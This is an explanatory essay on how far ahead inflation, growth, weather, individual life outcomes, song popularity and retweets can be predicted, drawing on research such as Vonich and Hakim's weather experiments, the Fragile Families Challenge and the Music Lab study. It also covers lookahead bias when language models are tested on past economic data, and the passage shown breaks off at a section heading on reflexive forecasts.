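Economists have long tried to forecast inflation with the Phillips curve, the idea that prices rise faster when unemployment is low. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), Atkeson and Ohanian compared Phillips curve models with a simple rule that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. None of the models they tried was more accurate than the rule for US inflation between the mid-1980s and the end of the 1990s.

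Stock and Watson explained part of this in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007). Inflation had become less volatile since the mid-1980s, so all kinds of forecasts had smaller errors. But the part of inflation that models could predict had also shrunk, which made it harder for them to improve on a simple rule.

Stock and Watson's *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (2008) found that Phillips curve models, which use unemployment to forecast inflation, beat good rules based on past inflation alone when unemployment was more than about 1.5 percentage points from its normal level. Otherwise they did no better or did worse. This makes sense if unemployment has a real but modest effect on prices. A small departure from normal would then change inflation by less than the usual noise, while a deep recession could lower it noticeably. The unemployment rate is known within weeks,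 so a forecaster could use this finding in real time, but economists disagree about what level is normal.

A single test period can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model that looks useless over 15 calm years may be valuable in the next slump, and one fitted to a turbulent decade may be less accurate than a simple rule when conditions are calm. The relationship a model relies on can also change when policy changes.

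### What stays predictable for decades

Population ageing is predictable because most of the people who will be old in the coming decades are already alive. Everyone who will be 65 or older in 2050 was born by 1985, so a statistician can count them today and subtract expected deaths. Migration and changes in death rates add some error. The share of old people in the population is less certain than their number because it also depends on future births. However, births change the working-age population only after 15 to 20 years. Much of the future cost of pensions is therefore predictable, even when nobody can say whether there will be a recession next year.

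Growth in rich countries looks steady over long periods. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, with booms and slumps mostly averaging out. That rate is a good baseline for forecasting US growth over the next few decades, but it is almost no help in predicting growth in any particular year.

Trends in fast-growing countries are much less reliable. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Pritchett and Summers argued that forecasters were wrong to extend the rapid growth of China and India far into the future. A country's growth in one decade has correlated only weakly with its growth in the next. Earlier work by Easterly, Kremer, Pritchett and Summers put the correlation at about 0.1 to 0.3. Unusually fast growth has tended to slow towards the world average.

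Suppose the world average is 2% a year, a country has just grown at 8%, and the correlation is 0.3. If growth rates are about equally spread out in both decades, the best forecast from these facts is

$$2\% + 0.3 \times (8\% - 2\%) = 3.8\%.$$

If growth continued at its trend of 8% a year, output would rise by 116% over ten years, compared with 45% if growth slowed to about 3.8%. Historically, rapid growth has usually slowed toward the average. Pritchett and Summers did not think a sharp slowdown in China was inevitable, but a forecaster needs a reason to depart so far from the historical pattern, such as knowledge of a country's institutions or investment.

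Even a fairly confident forecast of average growth leaves great uncertainty about output a century later, because differences in growth rates compound. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (2018), Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus combined a survey of experts with a statistical analysis. They estimated median growth in world output per person of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At 2.1%, output per person in 2100 would be about 6.5 times its 2010 level. It would be about 2.4 times that level if growth were one standard deviation lower, and 17 times if it were one higher. If the distribution is roughly normal, there is about a one in three chance that the outcome will fall outside this range.

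### Tests of AI models on economic data

AI models are hard to test on past economic data because they may have learned the outcomes in training. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici in which a language model forecast inflation with smaller errors than the US Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. But Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, point out that the model's training data covered the forecast period, 2019 to 2023. The model may therefore have done well by remembering the outcomes.

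Some researchers tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models follow this instruction. They gave a model economic statistics from 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after 2002, and asked for the US interest rate a year ahead. They repeated the question with the same statistics but a false current date, later than the model's release. A model that followed the instruction should have given similar forecasts both times. None of the models they tested passed. In one example with the real date, Kimi-K2 cited the experience of the 1990s and forecast that the rate would reach 5.0% by May 2006, which was exactly right.

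Testing a language model only on events after its training avoids lookahead bias, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that this leaves too short a period for a powerful test. Quarterly data make this worse, since a model released two years ago can be tested on only eight new GDP figures. Another solution is to train a separate model for each year on text from before that year. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduced such models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models.

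Arunkumar and colleagues tested how much ordinary models remember about past US growth by comparing them with date-limited models, whose training text came from before most of the quarters tested. They asked each model whether growth had been above 2% in a named quarter, without giving it any economic data. They scored the answers by how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing would score 0.5. The date-limited models scored up to 0.64, apparently because some eras had more growth than others. Seven ordinary open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and most of them clearly beat the date-limited models on the same questions.

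The researchers then had each model read statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve and added its readings to a statistical estimate of growth in the current quarter. Using readings from models that could have known the outcomes, rather than from the date-limited models, changed the error by between −3.4% and +0.9%. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 9% or more, so it neither found a benefit from memory nor ruled one out. Adding the text did not reliably improve the estimates. Without it, the statistical model had an error of 1.91 points for GDP growth, compared with 1.89 for a running average of past growth. It did much better on inflation, with an error of 1.15 points compared with 2.41 for the running average. The language models had at most 14 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

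Carriero and colleagues avoided memory in a different way. They trained a small model, MACROCAST, on about ten million artificial series and then adapted it each month with simulations based only on the data published by that month. From 1999 to 2024 they compared it with a simple rule that predicts each of 123 US series from its own latest value, leaving out the first half of 2020. In the table, 1 means the same error as the simple rule, and lower is better:

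| Series | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 123 series | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Payroll employment | 0.747 | 0.849 | 0.900 |
| Federal Reserve's policy interest rate | 0.863 | 0.952 | 0.989 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.958 | 0.992 | 1.001 |
| Industrial production | 0.987 | 0.992 | 1.002 |

MACROCAST's advantage over the simple rule was usually small and almost gone after a year, with employment the main exception. Chronos-2, a time-series model with 120 times as many parameters, scored 0.996 at 12 months, practically the same as MACROCAST and barely better than the simple rule. Chronos-2 may even have had an unfair advantage, because nothing ensured that its training data excluded the outcomes. Both models used only economic statistics, so their forecasts could not account for news such as an announced tax rise.

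## How small errors and later shocks grow

Small errors in measuring the present state of a chaotic system grow with time until forecasts fail. In other systems, forecasts fail because new events, which nobody could have measured at the start, keep changing the outcome. Both processes make accuracy decline towards the baseline as the forecast horizon lengthens. More precise measurement of the present lets forecasters predict a chaotic system further ahead, but it does little to reduce errors caused by later events.

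### Pinball and the return to precision

A system is chaotic in the strict sense if it follows fixed rules and two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially. Suppose the gap between them grows at rate $\lambda$, the initial measurement error is $\varepsilon_0$, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\varepsilon_{\max}$. The forecast then lasts for

$$T = \frac{\ln(\varepsilon_{\max}/\varepsilon_0)}{\lambda}.$$

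Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time, however precise the measurement already was.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and at least $L$ = 5 cm from the next. Imagine two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance $d$ apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at points where the surface faces slightly different ways, and the angle between those directions is at least $d/R$. A bounce doubles that angle, so by the time the balls reach the next disk they are at least

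$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

apart. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the middle while the other missed it.

With an initial error of 0.1 mm, the formula gives 3.3 bounces before the error reaches 2 cm. Measuring a thousand times more precisely raises this to 7.6 bounces, and another thousandfold improvement, down to the width of an atom, raises it to 11.9. At that scale quantum mechanics prevents further gains, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. The geometry is easy, so only missing information about the ball limits the prediction. Good players still score highly by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the part of the table where they can't predict its path.

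### Shocks that have not happened yet

In most economic models the future is uncertain even for someone who measures the present perfectly. The simplest example is a series that keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of its deviation from the average each period and then receives a random shock $e$:

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + e_{t+1}.$$

Future shocks average zero, so the best forecast $h$ periods ahead is $\varphi^h x_t$. The predictable share of the series' variance at that horizon is $\varphi^{2h}$, which is Galbraith and Tkacz's "content". With $\varphi = 0.9$, this share is 81% one period ahead, 43% at four periods and 8% at twelve.

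These figures assume a perfect measurement of today's value, so better measurement can't raise them. In this model, a measurement error also affects forecasts less the further ahead they look. If a forecaster's estimate of today's value is one point too high, the forecast for four periods ahead is 0.66 points too high, and the forecast for twelve periods ahead is only 0.28 points too high.

The two processes also differ in when forecasts lose accuracy. The series above loses 19 percentage points of predictability in the first period and less in each later one. Forecasts of a chaotic system with a small starting error stay nearly perfect for a while and then fail quickly. A long record with many horizons would show this difference, but a study like Tetlock's, with only three horizons and a handful of events, would not.

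Whether an event is a shock depends on what the forecaster knows, as Japan's pre-announced tax rises showed. Chaos in one system can also produce shocks in another. For example, a drought is a shock to someone forecasting food prices from economic data, even though it developed from earlier weather according to the laws of physics.

### What weather forecasters have gained

Weather is the best-measured example of chaos. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) report in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. That pace continued, and Rabier equates the seven-day forecast of 2020 with the five-day forecast of 2000 in *50 years of ECMWF*, a presentation on the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

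This steady gain required enormous growth in computing power and satellite data. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) guess that exponentially more computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem. Given the logarithm in the formula, one would expect the resulting gain to be linear.

Some of the remaining error comes from the models rather than the measurements. ECMWF began issuing machine-learning forecasts in 2025, alongside those from its physics-based system. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the new system's errors were typically 5% to 15% smaller in the medium range, which extends to about two weeks. For rain and snow, the improvement added half a day to a day of lead time, or roughly five to ten years of progress at the historical rate. Both systems start from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather,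 so this gain came from a better model.

Heninger and Johnson are too pessimistic when they say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days. After upgrading its physics-based system, ECMWF reported that its forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above Europe kept a 25% advantage over the climate baseline for slightly more than ten days.

### The two-week limit

Many meteorologists believe that no measurement, however precise, could extend detailed forecasts much beyond two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks.

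In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason why weather forecasts are limited. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and errors in the small ones grow fastest, then spread to larger ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, and each step further down in size takes 60% as long as the step above it. A forecaster who measures smaller and smaller motions then gains 4 days, 2.4 days, 1.44 days and so on. The total cannot exceed 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10 days, even with almost perfect measurements. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. It is a harsher limit than in pinball, where each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds four predictable bounces until quantum mechanics prevents further improvement.

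Later estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim cite one study in which cutting the starting error tenfold would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts gave some skill up to about 23 days ahead.

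Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit by searching for better starting conditions after the fact. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process many times, which cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33, although the changes to the starting state were no larger than typical errors in estimating the current weather.

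Vonich and Hakim argued that if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have produced a useful forecast beyond that point. But their method uses the known outcome to adjust the starting state, so nobody can use it to forecast. The adjusted states may also happen to cancel GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to a different model, Pangu-Weather, that model's error fell by 21% at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of this difference arose because Pangu-Weather could not take in all of the adjusted data.

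Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the case for a longer limit. They kept the starting states fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers also cut the error at ten days by 86%, and one with only 1,536 cut it by 71%. The size of the improvement therefore can't be used to tell whether the error came from the starting state or the model. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's improvement from the new starting states alone then fell from 79% to 31%. They now doubt that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit in the atmosphere. Two to three weeks remains the better estimate for day-to-day weather.

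Models like GraphCast are also poorly suited to measuring this limit, because they lack the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent AI weather models failed to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained on all the variables at short time steps reproduced the rapid growth of small errors. Models trained only on the slow variables, at longer time steps, did not reproduce it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times more accurate.

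### Are economies and societies chaotic?

Lohse (2025) argues in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* that small events with large consequences do not establish that politics is chaotic, though people often cite them as evidence. Establishing chaos would require describing the system with deterministic equations and showing that tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. A favourite example is from November 1989, when a spokesman for East Germany's ruling party improvised an answer at a press conference and the Berlin Wall opened that night. Other explanations fit this story equally well. The answer may have been a shock, or East Germany may already have been so unstable that the wall would soon have opened anyway.

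Economists have used formal tests to look for chaos in their data. Brock, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, requires that a chaotic series depend on only a few underlying variables, unlike random numbers, and that nearby states move apart. He judged the evidence for this kind of chaos in postwar US output weak. *Is There Chaos in the World Economy?* tested output in several countries for a positive Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate $\lambda$ in the formula above, and rejected it in many cases. One interpretation is that outside shocks explain business cycles better than chaos within the economy does. Researchers using other methods have also failed to confirm reports of chaos. Montoro and Paz (1997) found none in a measure of the US money supply, although several earlier studies had.

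Economies could still be chaotic despite these results. The tests need long, precise records, and eighty years of quarterly output provide only 320 observations. The tests must also follow small gaps as they grow, which is difficult with statistics as imprecise as those for output. Chaos involving thousands of variables would look like noise in such data. Lohse adds that for many social systems it is unclear which variables to measure or where the system ends. Still, if most of the error in growth forecasts comes from later shocks, that would explain why adding more economic series barely extended the forecasts' horizon.

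### Why averages can outlast paths

In a chaotic system, some things stay predictable after the exact path is lost. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for small weather events at hours to days, for large-scale weather patterns at about a month, and for unusual states of the global circulation at about a season. At longer ranges, forecasters have to average over larger areas and longer periods to find anything predictable. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) applies this idea in an AI model that forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model performed about as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble overall and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

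Forecasters can often do without the small details because only their average effect matters. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting the weather purely from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now do it with about 40 years of data, which the researchers think is partly because the models learn how small motions affect large ones on average, without tracking each small motion. Lohse similarly points out that sociologists can make rough predictions about organisations from stable patterns, without knowing what each member is thinking.

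Averaging reduces errors only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose each of 10,000 households changes its spending unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 20%. If the changes are independent, the standard deviation of their average is only 0.2%. But if a recession or boom can also shift every household's spending together, with a standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation of the average is about 2%, and adding more households barely reduces it.

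Growth can be unpredictable next year but steady over a generation because shocks that fade quickly mostly cancel out over time. Suppose quarterly growth, stated as an annual rate, averages 2% with a standard deviation of 3 points and persistence $\varphi$ of 0.3. A forecaster can predict 9% of the variance one quarter ahead and less than 1% two quarters ahead. Yet average growth over 40 years has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. If shocks were permanent ($\varphi = 1$), they would accumulate instead, and the typical forecast error would double each time the horizon quadrupled.

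The calculation also assumes that the long-run average stays at 2%. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started. Societies can change their averages by inventing things and adapting to them. In its account of a 2016 workshop on the limits to prediction, the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, calls chaos "a fairly mild challenge" compared with evolution, adaptation and innovation. It says technology forecasts even five to ten years ahead are often little better than guesses.

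## Predicting individual lives and cultural hits

Demographers can forecast how many old people a country will have, but individual lifespans are harder to predict. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best model, which used core social and demographic facts, explained only 1.3% of the variation in age at death. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years, so it barely distinguished people who died early from people who lived long.

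That 1.3% is an R² of 0.013. R² is the same quantity as Galbraith and Tkacz's "content", and for a yes-or-no outcome it measures the improvement in Brier score over predicting the base rate. Researchers have used R² to look for the highest accuracy anyone could reach in predicting individual lives, songs and online posts.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to predict life outcomes, a 2017 contest based on a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and children and visited the families' homes. Contestants therefore had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9.

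Contestants predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. This was easier than real forecasting, because the models could learn from other families' outcomes at age 15.

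The best of 160 teams reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 shrinks the typical error by only 11%. The gain for eviction was tiny. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the share of evicted families in the training data as 6%, so always predicting a 6% chance of eviction would give a Brier score of about 0.056, and an R² of 0.05 lowers that to about 0.054.

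A model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the same outcome, or a closely related one, measured at age 9.

The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and averaging them helped little. The teams also tended to fail on the same families. This suggests that the choice of method was not the main problem. A shortage of cases could still explain the errors, since every team learned from the same 2,121 families.

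The six outcomes might also have happened to be unusually hard to predict. To test this, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

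Some outcomes were much more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But the elaborate models added little to this accuracy. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, their median advantage over a model with a single variable was 0.06. The advantage was about 0.3 for height, but the simple model matched the best one once it included a second variable, the child's height relative to other children at age 9. As with borders and nuclear weapons, much of the accuracy seems to come from things that change slowly.

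### What the survey missed

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the error came from. They deliberately included many children whose grades the winning model had predicted badly. They looked for causes of both learning error and irreducible error, which no model could avoid with these data.

Some of the irreducible error came from events after age 9, which data collected by that age could not have included. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, on a scale from 1 to 4, for a boy called Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered.

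Better survey questions might have improved the predictions in other cases. Lola's average was 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. The survey had not measured that kind of support. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Hennessey's average was 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

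These explanations are plausible, but the families gave them in hindsight. Other children have lost a parent or played too many video games without failing at school. The interviews also can't show how much of the total error each cause accounts for. A more useful result is that Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions much better.

Learning error is also hard to remove, in this case because the data cover too few families for so many variables. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible kinds of child, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 families.

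Collecting data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error, but it could increase learning error because the model would have more to learn from the same number of families.

### Six million people or one good question

A Dutch contest came close to testing the two separately. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023. One version of the task used government registers covering about six million people, with data on income, jobs, housing and relatives going back to 1995. The other used a survey that had known outcomes for only 1,382 people but included whether they intended to have children.

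Sivak and colleagues scored the entries with F1, which combines the share of actual parents a model identifies with the share of its "yes" predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The first row of the table follows from the share of people who had a child, which was 15% in the registers and 22% in the survey.

| Prediction | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 0.26 | 0.36 |
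| Age, sex, education, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intentions only | – | 0.64 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The best models scored three times as high as the demographic baseline, but that baseline is weak. It predicted a child only when the estimated chance was above 50%, and so it scored worse than predicting a child for everyone. Stated intentions were a much stronger baseline, which only 38% of the survey models beat.

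The survey scores are higher partly because more people in the survey had children. After adjusting for this, Sivak and colleagues still found the survey model slightly ahead, at 0.63. They also ran both models on the same people, and the register model had the larger squared error.

More cases helped up to a point. When the researchers trained the best register model on a sample as small as the survey, its score fell from 0.59 to 0.50. But most of the gain came from the first 100,000 or so people, and the next few million added little. Beyond that point, the model mainly lacked facts that the registers don't contain, evidently including people's plans. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 for people in both datasets, so the registers did contain some information that the survey lacked.

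Newer models might extract more from the same records. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, which treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. According to *LifeSentence* (2026), life2vec was trained on registers covering six million Danes, and its results showed that the order of events helps to predict deaths and other outcomes. In the Dutch contest, an adapted version of life2vec and a language model each scored 0.57, just below the 0.59 scored by a conventional method based on decision trees.

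That comparison is now rather old. The contest closed in October 2024, and each team could submit only one register model. *LifeSentence* reports a language model that learned from about 65,000 people and outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks. If that result holds, some of the error in earlier work was learning error. But a model can beat traditional models without being very accurate, as the Fragile Families results show.

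### A ceiling for births

Births are unusual because researchers know something about the chance involved. Two couples with the same plans and fertility may conceive in different months, and some pregnancies end in miscarriage. Sivak and colleagues used medical estimates of these probabilities to simulate births in an artificial population.

In the simulation, everyone who has a partner and wants a child within three years starts trying to conceive immediately and keeps trying. Everyone else has a child only if contraception fails. The researchers then predicted the simulated births from age, partnership and intentions, which are the only causes of births in the simulation apart from chance. The remaining error gives the ceiling in the table.

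The range is wide because nobody knows how many births result from contraceptive failure. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned. If all of these were random, the ceiling for the survey would be 0.86, and if only 1% of births were random, it would be 0.94. The survey test included 395 people, so the best model's score could plausibly be from 0.68 to 0.83. This slightly overlaps the range for the lower ceiling, 0.81 to 0.92, but most of the evidence suggests that the best model does score below the ceiling.

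The estimated ceiling could be too low, because genetic or medical data might predict some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as luck. It could also be too high, because the simulation ignores that people change their minds, separate or postpone trying for a child. Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate. More reliable contraception would raise the ceiling by making births easier to predict.

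### Eight worlds of songs

Cultural products raise a similar problem. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. They may have misjudged it, or its later success may have been luck. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, point out that settling the question would require returning to the day of publication and rerunning history several times.

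The Music Lab experiment did this on a small scale. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned visitors to separate "worlds". In one world, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In eight others, they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

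The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second the eight worlds with visible counts listed them by popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. Each of these worlds had about 700 visitors per run.

Visible download counts made success more unequal. In both runs, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds with counts than in the world without them. The counts also made success less predictable. A song's share of downloads differed more between those eight worlds than between two halves of the visitors who saw no counts, whom the researchers repeatedly split at random. Both effects were stronger when the page ranked songs by popularity.

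Quality still mattered. The songs that people liked best without seeing the counts rarely did badly among people who saw them, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts later repeated the experiment with 2,930 mostly older visitors and got similar results.

Pólya's urn, a standard model, shows how copying can have this effect. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new visitor chooses a song with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. After 700 visitors, the first song's share is equally likely to be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If visitors tossed a fair coin instead, the standard deviation would be about 2 points. Real listeners also have their own tastes, so the effect in Music Lab was weaker.

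The urn also becomes predictable after the early downloads. After the first 100 visitors, the standard deviation of the song's final share is at most 5 percentage points, because a few more downloads no longer change the proportions much. A hit that is almost impossible to pick on the day of release can therefore be fairly easy to pick a little later.

Even false early popularity can make a song more popular. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers showed visitors an inverted popularity ranking, and most songs' false popularity became real over time.

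### Predicting retweets

Twitter provides far more data than any record company has. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often users would share each of 852 million tweets containing links. They trained their models on the first three weeks of February 2015 and tested them on the fourth.

Facts about the content were almost useless for predicting a tweet's success, with an R² below 0.05 even when the model included how earlier tweets of the same link had done. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave an R² of nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised this to 0.42, or 0.48 on the tweets with the most complete data. The user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the facts combined.

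Other researchers reported better results, but often on easier questions. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) predicts how much further posts will spread once they have reached a given number of people. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking". It works for the same reason that the urn becomes predictable, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to post.

Martin and colleagues then asked how accurate a forecast could be with perfect knowledge. They simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users, in which each person who shared a post passed it on to each follower with a fixed probability. They ran every combination of starting user and post 1,000 times. The variation among runs of the same combination is the error that would remain for a forecaster who knew the user, the network and exactly how contagious the post was.

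If all posts were equally contagious, at a level matching the average number of retweets on Twitter, this forecaster would reach an R² of 0.93. If contagiousness varied by just 15% between posts, R² would fall to 0.60, even if the forecaster still knew each post's exact contagiousness. This is probably because more contagious posts spread further and their final size varies much more from run to run. Errors in estimating contagiousness also lowered R². In one version with equally contagious posts, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error rose from 20% to 30%.

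Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic ceiling is not far above their 0.48. Their simulation makes this plausible, but its results depend heavily on its assumptions. It treats each decision to share as random, but a forecaster who knew which followers were online and what they cared about might do better. Martin and colleagues also acknowledge that a more realistic model of how posts spread could give different numbers.

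### When does failure show a limit?

Yan and Rahal argue that nobody knows how much of today's error is permanent, so a model's failure doesn't establish a limit on how accurate predictions can become. A poor score doesn't separate true randomness from the errors that research can reduce, which come from measuring the outcome badly, measuring the predictors badly or incompletely, and using the wrong model. They also worry that calling lives unpredictable will discourage people from developing forecasts that could help prevent harm.

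New kinds of data sometimes improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. Estimates based only on conventional survey questions might therefore understate how predictable these outcomes are.

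The objection defeats any claim that the Fragile Families Challenge found the limit for predicting grades. The agreement between 160 teams is decent evidence that another method of the same kind would not have helped much, but it doesn't show that variables no team had would not have helped, and the interviews identified some of these. Martin and colleagues' empirical result has the same weakness. They note that an earlier Twitter model was almost perfectly calibrated but explained only a third of the variation, and they take this as a sign of inherent randomness. Missing information would produce the same pattern, as it does for the 70% coin without the camera.

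The simulations of births and retweets partly avoid the objection, because they calculate the limit on predictability from a random process instead of from a model's failures. But the accuracy of that limit depends on how accurately the process is described. The description of conception is based on medical evidence, while the description of retweeting is based on a much rougher model of how people behave.

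Music Lab comes closest to escaping it. Anyone forecasting from facts that were the same in all eight worlds must give a song the same forecast $f$ in each. If the song's actual share in world $j$ is $m_j$ and its average share is $\bar m$, the forecaster's mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(m_j - f)^2 = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(m_j - \bar m)^2 + (f - \bar m)^2.$$

The forecaster can influence only the last term. Learning something new about the song's melody, or about teenagers' tastes in general, could bring $f$ closer to $\bar m$ but could not reduce the spread between worlds. The limit would therefore remain even if the forecaster measured more variables, provided those variables were the same in every world.

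Different people visited each world, in a different order. Laplace's all-knowing intellect could have predicted more of the songs' success, because it would have known every visitor's tastes and when each would arrive. No record company has that information when it releases a song. The argument is harder to make for individual lives, because nobody can raise the same child eight times and compare the outcomes.

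## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A false popularity ranking made some of the Music Lab songs genuinely popular, and a published forecast can similarly change the outcome it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made reliable economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his reasoning in *Performative Prediction*, any economic forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that alters the predicted outcome. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because a storm takes the same course whether or not anyone forecasts it. Reflexivity is the general term for the effect that beliefs and forecasts about a system have on it.

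In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a belief that starts out false but leads people to make it true. His best-known example is a run on a healthy bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, and depositors hurry to withdraw their money. The bank then fails because it has lent out most of that money and can't repay everyone at once. Forecasts can also make themselves false. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and congest it.

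### Forecasts that stay right after publication

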